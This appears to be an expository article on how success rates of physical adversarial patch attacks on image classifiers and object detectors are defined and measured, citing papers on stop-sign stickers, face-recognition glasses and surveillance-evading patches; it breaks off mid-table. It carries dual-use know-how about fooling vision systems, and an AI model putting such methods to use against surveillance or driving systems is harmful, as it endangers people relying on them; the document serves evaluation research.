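# How success is measured in physical attacks on image classifiers and object detectors

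## What classifiers and detectors output, and what a success rate is made of

A physical adversarial attack alters a real object, for example with a printed patch, a sticker on a road sign or a patterned shirt, so that a computer vision model misclassifies the object or fails to detect it. Suppose a pedestrian wears a patch that lowers a detector's score for "person" from 0.9 to 0.45. If the detector's operator discards everything that scores below 0.5, the pedestrian drops out of the output and the attack succeeds. If the cutoff is 0.4 instead, the pedestrian stays in the output and the attack fails, even though the patch, the camera and the model are the same.

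Papers on these attacks usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of counted trials in which the attack succeeded. A drop in confidence score is a different measure. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that the average confidence of object detectors fell from 0.97 to 0.66 when the researchers added their patches digitally, but only to 0.90 when they printed the patches and stuck them on. Neither average shows how many individual detections fell below 0.5, so a success rate can't be calculated from them.

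### How a physical test works

The attacker designs a pattern on a computer, prints it and fixes it to an object. A camera then turns the scene back into pixels, and the model receives those pixels. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on detectors, writes the model's input as

x + T_P2D(T_D2P(δ))

where x is the clean image, δ is the pattern as designed, T_D2P is the step from digital file to physical thing, and T_P2D is the step back through the camera. Both steps change the pattern. In the 2025 experiments with printed stickers, 99.34% of pixels on average differed between the digital patch and its print. What the attacker gains from the detour is independence from the computer that runs the model. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) traces this to early experiments in which researchers printed adversarial images and photographed them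 again: the images still fooled the model, so an attacker no longer needed direct access to the data fed into it.

In a typical test, Yuan and Zhang (2026, *AdvScene*) attached a printed patch to the one target object in each of seven scenes (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder) and photographed each object from many camera positions. They ran the photographs through an image classifier, and the patch worked in 45.26% of them.

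*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports two kinds of experiment. In one, the researchers printed whole images that already contained the patch and photographed the prints. In the other, they placed printed patches in real scenes and recorded the results. Many papers also score patches that a program has pasted into stored photographs and still call the attack physical. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) do this in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, but they state plainly that "physical" refers to their threat model.

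### What a classifier returns

An image classifier takes a whole image and returns one score for each of its classes. The scores usually add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the top-1 answer. The output for a photograph of a stop sign might be 0.70 for "stop sign", 0.20 for "speed limit" and 0.10 spread over the other classes.

If a sticker on the sign changes the scores to 0.40 for "stop sign" and 0.45 for "speed limit", the top-1 answer becomes "speed limit". With scores of 0.45 and 0.40, the answer would still be "stop sign", although the two outputs hardly differ. Scoring a classifier by its top-1 answer needs no confidence threshold, because the class with the highest score is the answer, however low that score is.

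### What a detector returns

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and, in most designs, a score. The list has no fixed length because an image can contain several objects or none. To produce it, most detectors generate many candidate boxes and discard nearly all of them.

The network first produces candidate detections. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which the network divides the image into grids of several scales, and each grid cell is responsible for objects whose centre lies in it. A candidate consists of four numbers for the position and size of the box, an objectness score between 0 and 1 (how likely the box is to hold any object), and a probability for each class. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current member of the widely used YOLO family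 whose dense output contains 8,400 candidates per image.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines each candidate's overall confidence score as its objectness score multiplied by the score of its predicted class. Some models don't estimate objectness separately, and *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that in those models the class score also serves as the objectness score.

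As in the opening example, the detector then discards every candidate whose confidence is below the confidence threshold, γ. Someone has to choose γ, and Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) observed in *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* that a bad choice gives a detector many false detections or many misses.

Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes an algorithm that sorts the boxes by score, moves the best one to the final list, deletes every remaining box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. That limit is a setting inside the detector, separate from the overlap threshold that researchers use for scoring, which is discussed below.

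Here is the whole sequence for one pedestrian, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | Clean image: objectness × class score | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| A: the whole person | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 |
| B: the whole person, slightly to the left | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36 |
| C: a lamp post taken for a person | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 |

On the clean image, a γ of 0.5 removes C and NMS removes B as a duplicate of A, leaving one correct box. With the patch, the same γ removes all three candidates, so the final list is empty. Lowering γ to 0.4 keeps only A. At 0.3, both A and B remain, but NMS then removes B, so the output is again only A.

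Because of the order of the steps, an attack can remove the best box and leave a slightly worse one in its place. If the patch had lowered A to 0.35 and left B at 0.45, a γ of 0.4 would have removed A and kept B, which NMS deletes on the clean image. Cao and colleagues expect that when an attack lowers only the confidence, boxes with poorer overlap and moderate confidence may become the final output.

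Some current detectors don't need NMS. DETR-type detectors, which Zhao and colleagues adapted for real-time use, learn to produce one box per object. YOLO26's default output also needs no NMS and contains at most 300 detections per image. Both kinds still give each box a score, so γ still applies. Vision-language models instead take an image and a written request and answer in text. The ones Liang and colleagues tested write box coordinates without scores, so γ cannot be applied to them.

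### Matching the boxes to the scene

To score a detector, researchers compare its final list with a set of reference boxes, the boxes they treat as the truth. The comparison rests on intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area of the intersection / area of the union

For example, a reference box around a pedestrian might be 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, with an area of 20,000 pixels. If a detected box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the detected box is also 40 pixels too low, the shared area shrinks to 80 × 160 = 12,800, the union grows to 27,200, and the IoU is 0.47. An error of one fifth of the width and one fifth of the height therefore lowers the IoU from 1 to less than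 half. A box that fits exactly around the head and chest, 100 pixels wide and 90 tall, has an IoU of 0.45 with the reference box.

The overlap threshold τ is the minimum IoU for two boxes to match. A common value is 0.5, and at that threshold only the first of these three boxes matches the pedestrian.

A classifier is correct when it outputs the right label. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) contrasts this with detection, where a box counts as a true positive only if it has the right class, overlaps a reference object sufficiently and has the highest score among the boxes that meet both conditions. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a mobile scouting robot, gives the remaining counting rules. Each reference object can yield at most one true positive. Every reported box without a match is a false positive, and every reference object without a match is a missed object, or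 false negative. A badly placed box therefore produces two errors, as with the head-and-chest box above, which is a false positive and leaves the pedestrian it partly covers as a missed object.

Two ratios summarise the counts:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + missed objects)

Precision is the share of reported boxes that match something real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a scene contains ten pedestrians and the detector reports nine boxes, eight of which match. Precision is 8/9, or 0.89, and recall is 0.8. All ten then put on patches, and the detector reports five boxes, four of which match. Precision falls slightly, to 0.8, while recall halves to 0.4. An attack that makes people disappear shows up mainly in recall, because precision counts only the boxes that the detector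 reports.

Precision and recall are each computed for one γ and one τ. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as γ varies.

### The success rate as a fraction

The success rate itself has a simple form. Yuan and Zhang write it as the mean of an indicator that equals 1 when the attack succeeds on an image and 0 when it fails, which amounts to

ASR = counted trials in which the success event occurred / all counted trials

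Before anyone can compute it, somebody has to settle five things.

The first is the event that counts as a success. With a classifier, researchers may accept any wrong answer (untargeted success) or only the wrong answer the attacker chose (targeted success). With a detector, the attacker may want a missing box (a hiding attack), a box with the wrong class (a mislabelling attack) or a box where there is no object (a fabrication attack). Researchers also need to define what counts as hiding. Nguyen and colleagues mention one paper in which an image counts as a success only if the attack suppresses every box in it.

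For a hiding attack, the threshold γ determines which boxes remain, and the threshold τ determines which of those count as being on the object.

Researchers must also choose reference boxes to compare a detector's output with. Liang and colleagues use datasets in which people drew the boxes. Cao and colleagues instead treat the detector's own output on the clean image as the ground truth, as earlier work on patches did.

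The denominator of a success rate is the number of trials counted. Researchers can count every image they have or only those on which the model gave the right output before the attack. Liang and colleagues count an image only if the model still detects the person behind a plain grey patch.

The last component of a success rate is the unit counted as one trial, which can be a video frame, an object within an image, a whole image or a whole encounter. *Zephyron* proposes measuring recall over encounters in addition to the usual metrics, because frames that show the same object are correlated.

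A compact formula can hold all five choices without showing them. For attacks on detectors, Cao and colleagues give the definition

ASR = 1 − TP/TP′

where TP′ is the number of reference objects and TP is the number that the detector still matches under attack. In the scene with ten patched pedestrians and four matches, this gives 1 − 4/10, or 60%, which is one minus recall. The event is the absence of a matching box with the right class, τ is 0.5, the reference boxes come from the clean image, every reference object is admitted, and the unit is the object. The value of γ appears nowhere in the formula, although it helps to determine both TP and TP′.

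The table lists the same choices for four other published rates. Chow and colleagues altered the pixels of digital images directly, but their fractions apply equally well to photographs of real objects.

| Rate | Success event | Thresholds | Reference | Trials admitted | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Zhang, targeted attack on a classifier | The model gives the attacker's label | None | The attacker's label | Every photograph | Photograph |
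| Chow and colleagues, hiding | No box on the attacked image sufficiently overlaps the original box | γ and τ | Detector's output on the clean image | Every object detected on the clean image | Object |
| Chow and colleagues, fabrication | The attacked image has more boxes than the clean one | γ | Number of boxes on the clean image | Every test image | Image |
| Liang and colleagues, hiding | No reported box sufficiently overlaps the person | τ = 0.5; γ = 0.5 or 0.3 for detectors, none for vision-language models | Boxes from the datasets' labels | Images on which the model finds the person behind a grey patch | Image with one person |

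## Which event counts as success: wrong label, chosen label, missing box or false box

Suppose a researcher puts an adversarial sticker on a stop sign, photographs the sign 20 times and runs the photographs through a classifier. The attacker wants the answer "speed limit". The classifier answers "stop sign" for 4 photographs, "speed limit" for 9, and something else, such as "yield", for the other 7. In 5 of the 20, "stop sign" is not even among the five classes with the highest scores. These invented results give three different success rates:

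untargeted ASR = (9 + 7) / 20 = 80%

targeted ASR = 9 / 20 = 45%

top-five ASR = 5 / 20 = 25%

The untargeted success rate is the classifier's top-1 error on the attacked photographs. For top-five success, the true class must be missing from the five highest-scoring classes.

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success. So is every top-five success, because a true class outside the top five can't be the top answer. On the same photographs, the targeted and top-five rates therefore can't exceed the untargeted rate, but either can be higher than the other. For example, if the attack aims to have a stop sign classified as "speed limit", a photograph that scores 0.45 for "speed limit" and 0.40 for "stop sign" is a targeted success but a top-five failure. If the top answer is "yield" and "stop sign" ranks sixth, the photograph counts as a top-five success but not a targeted one.

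The choice can also reverse a ranking. Here is the same sticker beside a second one, also with 20 photographs and invented numbers:

| | Sticker A | Sticker B |
|---|---|---|
| Read as "stop sign" | 4 | 8 |
| Read as "speed limit" (the chosen label) | 9 | 12 |
| Read as something else | 7 | 0 |
| Untargeted ASR | 80% | 60% |
| Targeted ASR | 45% | 60% |

Sticker A is better at stopping the classifier from recognising the sign, and sticker B is better at producing the label the attacker wants. If a paper reported only an attack success rate ("ASR") for each sticker, readers could not tell which kind of success it had measured.

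### How early physical attacks were scored

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues separated the two goals in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), an early paper on physical attacks against face recognition. They attached printed coloured patterns to the front of ordinary eyeglass frames. The wearer's goal was either dodging, which meant being classified as anyone else, or impersonation, which meant being classified as one particular person. They defined the success rate as the fraction of attempts in which the model's most probable class met the attacker's goal. Their later paper, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), equated dodging with untargeted attacks and impersonation with targeted ones.

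Three of the authors wore the glasses. They tested two models, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, and made a separate pair of glasses for each combination of wearer, goal and model. Each photo session produced 30 to 50 images.

| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
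| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unweighted average of the six dodging rates is 96%, against 68% for impersonation. The dodging and impersonation rates come from different glasses and different photographs, so this gap isn't quite comparable to the gap between 80% and 45% in the stop-sign example. Photographs that the model classified as a third person also don't count toward the impersonation rate, although the wearer would have dodged recognition in them. Wearer C needed larger frames against the smaller model because the standard size had failed in every dodging photograph.

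The last column shows results under a rule that many recognition systems could use, where the system returns no name if the highest probability is below some minimum. With this rule, wearer A's impersonation rate against the smaller model fell from 87.87% to 48.48%. If the researcher counts "no name" as a successful dodge, because the face was not recognised as the wearer's, the same rule can only help an attacker who is trying to dodge.

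Dodging is also meaningless unless the model was trained to recognize the wearer, since a model always misidentifies a stranger. Sharif and colleagues therefore trained both models on their own faces.

The success of an attack aimed at a chosen label seems to depend at least as much on the particular pair of attacker and target as on the number of classes. In digital tests on a third model, which had 2,622 celebrities as its classes, the simulated glasses always achieved dodging but achieved impersonation in only 91.67% of attempts. The researchers hypothesized that other people's classes lie between some attackers and their targets. With the printed glasses, however, success did not simply fall as the number of classes rose. Two of the three impersonations against the 143-person model succeeded in every photograph, while one against the 10-person model succeeded in only 16.13%.

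Two other early papers concern classifiers of everyday objects. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues designed a targeted patch, which makes a classifier give one chosen class for images of other things. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed objects with adversarial textures and sorted images of them as adversarial (the classifier gave the chosen class), misclassified (it gave another wrong class) or correct.

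This three-way split is more useful than either success rate alone, because readers can calculate both rates from it but can't recover the split from the untargeted rate. Sticker A produces the attacker's chosen label 45% of the time, another wrong label 35% of the time and the correct label 20% of the time. For sticker B, the figures are 60%, 0% and 40%. The targeted rate is the first figure, and the untargeted rate is the sum of the first two.

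A targeted success is also less likely to happen by accident. A classifier may misread a clean sign that it sees from a steep angle, but it will seldom give the wrong label that the attacker chose. For roughly this reason, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures on clean images from their untargeted and disappearance rates but not from their targeted rate. In their rendered scenes, untargeted and disappearance attacks succeeded over a wider range of views than targeted attacks.

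### Three success rates for a detector

For detectors, Chow and colleagues define separate success rates for hiding, fabrication and mislabelling. In the formulas below, O(x) is the set of boxes the detector reports on a clean image x, O(x′) is the set it reports on the attacked version, and |O(x)| is the number of boxes in O(x). The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. T(c) is the wrong class the attacker has chosen for objects of class c.

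hiding ASR = Σₓ Σ_{o in O(x)} 1[no o′ in O(x′) has IoU(o, o′) ≥ τ] / Σₓ |O(x)|

fabrication ASR = Σₓ 1[|O(x′)| > |O(x)|] / number of images

mislabelling ASR = Σₓ Σ_{o in O(x)} 1[some o′ in O(x′) has IoU(o, o′) ≥ τ and class T(class of o)] / Σₓ |O(x)|

The formulas for hiding and fabrication give the two rates described earlier. The mislabelling rate is the share of original boxes that sufficiently overlap a box of the chosen wrong class.

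Suppose a detector reports a person, a dog, a car and a stop sign in a clean image, and the attacker has chosen "teddy bear" as the wrong label for all four. After the attack, the person's box is in the same place but is labelled "teddy bear", the dog has no box, the car and the stop sign are unchanged, and two new boxes have appeared on empty road. One of the four original boxes is missing, so the hiding rate is 25%. One of the four has the chosen label, so the mislabelling rate is also 25%. The detector now reports five boxes instead of four, so the image counts as a fabrication success.

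If only one false box had appeared on the road, it would have offset the missing dog. The detector would have reported four boxes both before and after, and the fabrication rate would have recorded a failure. Fifty false boxes would still count as one success, because the result depends only on whether the number of boxes has risen. The fabrication rate is also a fraction of images, while the other two rates are fractions of objects, so adding the three together would make no sense.

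The mislabelling rate is a targeted rate. Chow and colleagues pair it with a looser "misdetection rate", which counts any correctly placed box with a wrong class. In their digital tests, when the target was the wrong class the detector had considered least likely, fewer than 80% of objects received that label, but nearly 100% received some wrong label. When the target was the most likely wrong class, the two rates were closer together. A detector's targeted rate therefore depends on how hard the chosen label is to produce, as it did for the people wearing the glasses.

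### Why "untargeted" is ambiguous for detectors

A detector's output, unlike a classifier's single answer, can be wrong in several ways at once. Chow and colleagues say that an untargeted attack succeeds if the detector gives any incorrect result, whether objects vanish, appear or change labels. In four images they show, one untargeted attack on one detector produced false boxes in three and left no boxes in the fourth, a picture of two cats. They measure untargeted attacks by the drop in mAP and give no success rate for them.

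The meaning of "targeted" also varies. Chow and colleagues use it for hiding, fabrication and mislabelling attacks, because in each case the attacker chooses the kind of error. But a hiding attack has no chosen label, so someone used to classifiers could reasonably call it untargeted.

The ambiguity affects the count whenever a detector relabels an object. Suppose γ is 0.5 and, on a clean image, a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.9, so the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two patches then act on different parts of this product:

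| | Patch that lowers the class score | Patch that lowers objectness |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "Person" score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "Teddy bear" score | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Reported box | "Teddy bear", confidence 0.72 | None |
| Success if only "person" boxes count as detections | Yes | Yes |
| Success if a box of any class counts as a detection | No | Yes |
| Success if the event is a wrong label on a box | Yes | No |

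Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres that a person holds in front of the body to hide from YOLOv2, an older object detector. They tried minimising the class score for "person", the objectness score, and the product of the two. Minimising the class score tended to make the detector label the person as a different class. In one run that minimised the product, the patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class seemed to outscore "person". Minimising objectness alone did not have this problem.

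They then added the patches digitally to pedestrian photographs and measured how many people the detector still found. They used the detector's own boxes on the clean images as the ground truth.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises the class score | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product | 39.31% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% |

Thys and colleagues asked how many of a surveillance system's alarms the patches would prevent. If the system raises an alarm only when it detects a person, a person labelled "teddy bear" is a successful evasion. The recall figures don't show how many of the missed people had no box and how many had a box with another label. Under a stricter criterion that counts a box with any label as a detection, the success rates of the two patches that act on the class score could only stay the same or fall.

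*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) measures both targeted and untargeted success for a physical attack on stop-sign detection. With one sign in view, targeted success means almost the same as it does for a classifier, except that the detector must also put a box on the sign before giving it the attacker's chosen class. For untargeted success, the evaluator must decide whether a missing box and a wrongly labelled box both count. If both do, the untargeted rate is the share of trials without a correct stop-sign box, and it includes every targeted success. If only a missing box counts, no trial can be both a targeted and an untargeted success, and the untargeted rate can be lower than the targeted one.

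The right definition depends on what the detector's output is used for. A vehicle that brakes for any object in its path would stop for the teddy bear, so the hiding formula of Chow and colleagues, which ignores the class, fits that case better. A vehicle that has to detect stop signs specifically misses the sign once the label changes.

### Hiding, creating and altering products in a shop

In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested all three kinds of attack on one physical set-up. They put snacks and model fruit on a shelf under a webcam, as in an unstaffed shop where cameras identify what customers take. They trained one YOLOv5 detector on 21 kinds of snack and another on 10 kinds of fruit, placed printed patches in view, and recorded 150 consecutive frames for each combination they tried.

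Their "hiding", "creating" and "altering" attacks correspond to hiding, fabrication and mislabelling. If N is the number of objects, they measure hiding as 1 − (correct detections / N) and creating as (new detections of the chosen class) / N. Altering requires both that the original product disappears from the output and that the chosen one appears.

| Attack | Snacks | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 69.1% | 77.6% |
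| Creating | 24.0% | 44.6% |
| Altering | 10.1% | 10.2% |

The hiding rate is about seven times the altering rate in both columns, so a paper that reported only the hiding attack would make this shop look much more vulnerable than one that reported only the altering attack.

Some of the difference follows from the definitions, because altering needs two things to happen and hiding needs one. In most of the altering trials, the detector reported the original product in noticeably fewer frames, even where the chosen label did not appear. Na and colleagues describe this as a degree of hiding. They also show a failed trial in which the detector assigned the product to a class the attacker had not intended. The shop's records would be wrong in all these cases, but they count as failures in the altering rate.

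The teddy-bear problem also affects the hiding formula, which doesn't match the stated aim of the hiding patch. The researchers designed the patch so that the detector would not report the product as any class. But a correct detection requires the right class, so the formula as written also counts a relabelled product as hidden.

Success rates also vary widely between target classes, which an average hides. In digital tests on the fruit detector, altering patches that started from plain grey succeeded 23.4% of the time on average but 59.3% of the time for the easiest target. Creating patches reached 100% for one fruit. An attacker who doesn't care which false product appears could pick that fruit, but one who needs a particular product may have to target a class that rarely works. Researchers who report a targeted success rate therefore need to say whether they picked targets at random, averaged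 over all classes or took the best one.

### One summary number or separate rates

A single measure of overall damage has some appeal when there are this many possible events. The usual choice is mAP, which falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or puts boxes in the wrong place (a later section covers how it weighs these errors). An untargeted attack may make the detector miss objects in one image and report false ones in the next, so a hiding rate alone would miss part of its effect. A common measure also lets researchers compare attacks with different aims, and it leaves them less freedom to report whichever event gives the highest percentage.

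Very different failures can give nearly the same mAP. In digital tests by Chow and colleagues, one YOLOv3 detector's mAP fell from 83.43% on clean images to 0.32% under the hiding attack, which removes the detector's boxes, and to 0.25% under the fabrication attack, which adds a large number of false ones.

Na and colleagues provide a still clearer case with Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design from YOLO. They pasted patches into images, and the hiding and altering patches that started from plain grey reduced the detector's mAP on fruit from 0.994 to 0.106 and 0.105 respectively, so the two attacks are about equally strong by that measure. But the hiding attack achieved its aim for 92.2% of objects and the altering attack for only 2.1%, which is no better than the 2.4% from a patch of random noise.

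A summary number can also mislead about the kind of danger. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, attacked Faster R-CNN with a patch in images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They were testing a defence, but the figures for the undefended detector are the interesting ones here:

| | No attack | Patch attack |
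|---|---|---|
| mAP | 44.67% | 19.33% |
| Real objects with no matching box | 43.72% | 44.89% |
| Real objects with the wrong label | 3.54% | 3.47% |
| Real objects detected correctly | 52.74% | 51.64% |
| False boxes per image | 0.81 | 7.2 |

The mAP fell by more than half, and a reader might conclude that the patch makes cars or pedestrians disappear. It hardly did. The share of missed objects rose by about one percentage point, and the share of wrong labels fell slightly. What changed was the number of false boxes, which rose almost ninefold. A hiding rate would make this attack look useless, and a fabrication rate would make it look very effective. (The detector missed many objects even without the patch, partly because the reference labels include small boxes with no real object in them.)

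Separate rates for missed objects and false alarms can rank two attacks differently than mAP does. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked a detector that finds ships in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a moving radar builds up from its own reflected signals. They tested the attack only on digital images and proposed jamming the radar as a way to produce the effect physically. Besides mAP, they reported the share of ships the detector missed and the number of false alarms per image.

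| Attack | mAP at τ = 0.5 | Ships missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 4.0% | 0.043 |
| DPatch | 90.4% | 6.5% | 0.052 |
| RobustDPatch | 92.2% | 8.7% | 0.143 |
| AdvPatch | 64.0% | 30.4% | 0.668 |
| Their own attack | 37.2% | 41.3% | 1.021 |

DPatch lowers the detector's mAP more than RobustDPatch does, but RobustDPatch makes the detector miss more ships and raise nearly three times as many false alarms. The measures can disagree because mAP depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence, while the other two columns only count errors in a final list. DPatch and RobustDPatch are the two weakest attacks, and the differences between them are small. All three measures rank the two strongest attacks in the same order. A summary number like mAP is probably good enough to separate a strong attack from a weak one, but less reliable for close comparisons.

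A paper that defines several success rates can put only the best one in its abstract. The breakdown in Feng and colleagues makes this harder. Its three shares of real objects (missed, wrongly labelled and correctly detected) add up to 100%, both with and without the attack, so a change in one must show up in another. This is similar to dividing a classifier's results into adversarial, misclassified and correct groups. False boxes belong to no real object, so they need a separate count. Readers can use these four figures to calculate a hiding rate under either definition, by including or excluding the wrongly labelled objects. To calculate a targeted mislabelling rate, they would also need to know how many of the wrong labels were the chosen one.

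## Which trials count: clean failures, control patches and reference boxes

A pedestrian detector misses some people even when nobody carries a patch, and it may miss a few more when they hold up plain cardboard. If a researcher counts every missed person as a success, the attack's success rate includes those misses too.

Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians on clean images, 80 when each of them holds a sheet of grey cardboard, and 20 when each holds an adversarial patch of the same size. Suppose also that the 20 are among the 80, and the 80 among the 90. These invented results support five different figures:

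| What the researcher computes | Result |
|---|---|
| People missed with the patch, out of everyone | 80/100 = 80% |
| The same, out of people found on clean images | 70/90 = 78% |
| The same, out of people found behind cardboard | 60/80 = 75% |
| Share missed with the patch minus share missed on clean images | 80% − 10% = 70 points |
| Share missed with the patch minus share missed behind cardboard | 80% − 20% = 60 points |

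The five figures are fairly close because this detector is good and the patch is strong. They can differ widely if either is weak.

### Two early formulas for classifiers

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed adversarial images on office paper, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the photographs through an image classifier. They wanted to know how often printing and photographing an image undoes the attack, and they called this share the destruction rate:

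destruction rate = Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′)) · C(T(x′)) / Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′))

Here x is a clean image, x′ is its adversarial version, and T(x′) is a photograph of the printed x′. C is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the sums run over all the images. The denominator counts the images that the classifier gets right when clean but wrong after the attacker alters the file. The numerator counts how many of those it gets right again in the photograph.

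For example, suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and the adversarial files fool it on 60 of those 90. If it classifies 15 of those 60 files correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%. The calculation excludes the 10 images it misclassified from the start and the 30 on which the digital attack failed.

An attack can have a low destruction rate and still rarely fool the classifier. Suppose one attack fools it on 10 image files, and one of them no longer does so once printed and photographed. The destruction rate is 10%, and 9 photographs are still misclassified. If another attack fools it on 80 files and 24 fail in print, the rate is 30%, but 56 photographs are still misclassified. The measure works better for comparing conditions under a single attack, where the set of digital successes stays the same. *NO Need to Worry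 about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) uses it this way to compare camera distances.

The formula uses the classifier's result on the clean image only as a digital file. If a photograph is so blurred that the classifier would misclassify the clean print too, the attack still counts as having survived. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean images beside the adversarial ones and measured accuracy on both, which shows how much the photography alone reduces accuracy.

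Before counting, they also discarded any photograph in which a program failed to find one of the codes in the page's corners that marked where to crop. They typically lost 3% to 6% of the images this way and never more than 10%. If an attack succeeded on 60% of the remaining images after a loss of 10%, its success rate over all the images would be between 54% and 64%.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on real road signs and needed to rule out a different explanation, that the classifier had trouble with the viewpoint rather than the stickers. Their success rate is

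ASR = Σ 1[f(c) = y and f(c′) = y*] / Σ 1[f(c) = y]

where c is a photograph of the plain sign, c′ is a photograph of the sign with stickers from the same distance and angle, and f is the classifier. The right label is y, and y* is the label the attacker chose. A view enters the count only if the classifier reads the plain sign correctly from there. Both photographs come from a real camera, so this formula avoids the problem of the blurred print.

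Leaving out the views that fail without stickers doesn't always lower the success rate. Suppose a researcher photographs a stop sign from 20 positions, and the classifier reads the plain sign correctly from 16 of them:

| | Read correctly without stickers (16 views) | Misread without stickers (4 views) | Rate over all 20 | Rate over the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer with stickers | 12 | 4 | 80% | 75% |
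| The chosen label with stickers | 10 | 1 | 55% | 62.5% |

Excluding views that the classifier gets wrong even without the attack lowers the untargeted success rate, because those views are easy successes. It also raises the targeted rate, since the classifier rarely gives the attacker's chosen label for them.

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and got the classifier to output their chosen label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. Photographs with and without the stickers are easy to pair when the camera stands at a marked distance and angle, but harder to pair from a car because two drives past the same sign don't produce matching frames.

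### Whose boxes count as the truth

The reference boxes used to score a detector can come from human annotators or from the detector's own output on the clean images. Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own output, so the 100% recall they report on clean images is guaranteed and does not measure how well YOLOv2 finds people.

This method requires no manual labelling, so an attacker can prepare and test a patch on footage from the place where they intend to use it.

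Boxes drawn by people would also charge the detector's ordinary misses to the attack, which can reverse a comparison between two detectors. In this invented example, everyone whom a detector finds with the patch is someone it also finds without it:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the images | 100 | 100 |
| Found on clean images | 90 | 50 |
| Found with the patch | 30 | 25 |
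| ASR against boxes drawn by people | 70% | 75% |
| ASR against the detector's own clean boxes | 67% | 50% |

Detector B looks more vulnerable when human annotators draw the reference boxes, but the patch hid only 25 people from it, compared with 60 from detector A. Most of the people counted in detector B's 75% are people it would have missed anyway.

In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) benchmarked detectors for aerial images. For digital attacks, they used each detector's output on the clean images as the reference, setting its clean average precision (AP) to 100%, so that objects it missed even without an attack would not count as successful attacks. For physical tests, they built 1:400 scale scenes and recorded the average confidence for 18 aircraft, not a success rate.

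Using the detector's own boxes has drawbacks too. If a detector mistakes a lamp post for a person on the clean image, the lamp post goes into the reference as a person, and a patch that removes the false box counts as a success. Every detector also starts from 100%, so readers can't tell a good one from a poor one. And the detectors are no longer tested on the same people, since Detector B is scored on only 50, who are probably the easiest to see. A researcher can deal with most of these problems by scoring the attack against the detector's own boxes and also reporting the detector's clean recall against boxes drawn by people.

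### What a plain patch does by itself

Reference boxes from clean images exclude failures that happen without any patch, but not those that happen because something covers part of the person. To measure the failures caused by covering, researchers repeat the test with a control patch, which is a grey, blank or random-noise patch of the same size in the same place.

Thys and colleagues used random noise as a control patch. At γ = 0.4, recall was 26.46% with their best patch and 87.14% with noise, so the best patch hid 73.5% of the people and noise hid 12.9%, a difference of 60.7 percentage points.

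Another option is to ask what share of the people still found under noise the adversarial patch hid. If it also hid everyone whom the noise hid, the answer is 1 − 26.46/87.14, or 69.6%. Here are the same calculations for all three of their patches:

| Patch | Hidden, raw | After subtracting the noise result | Hidden among people found under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
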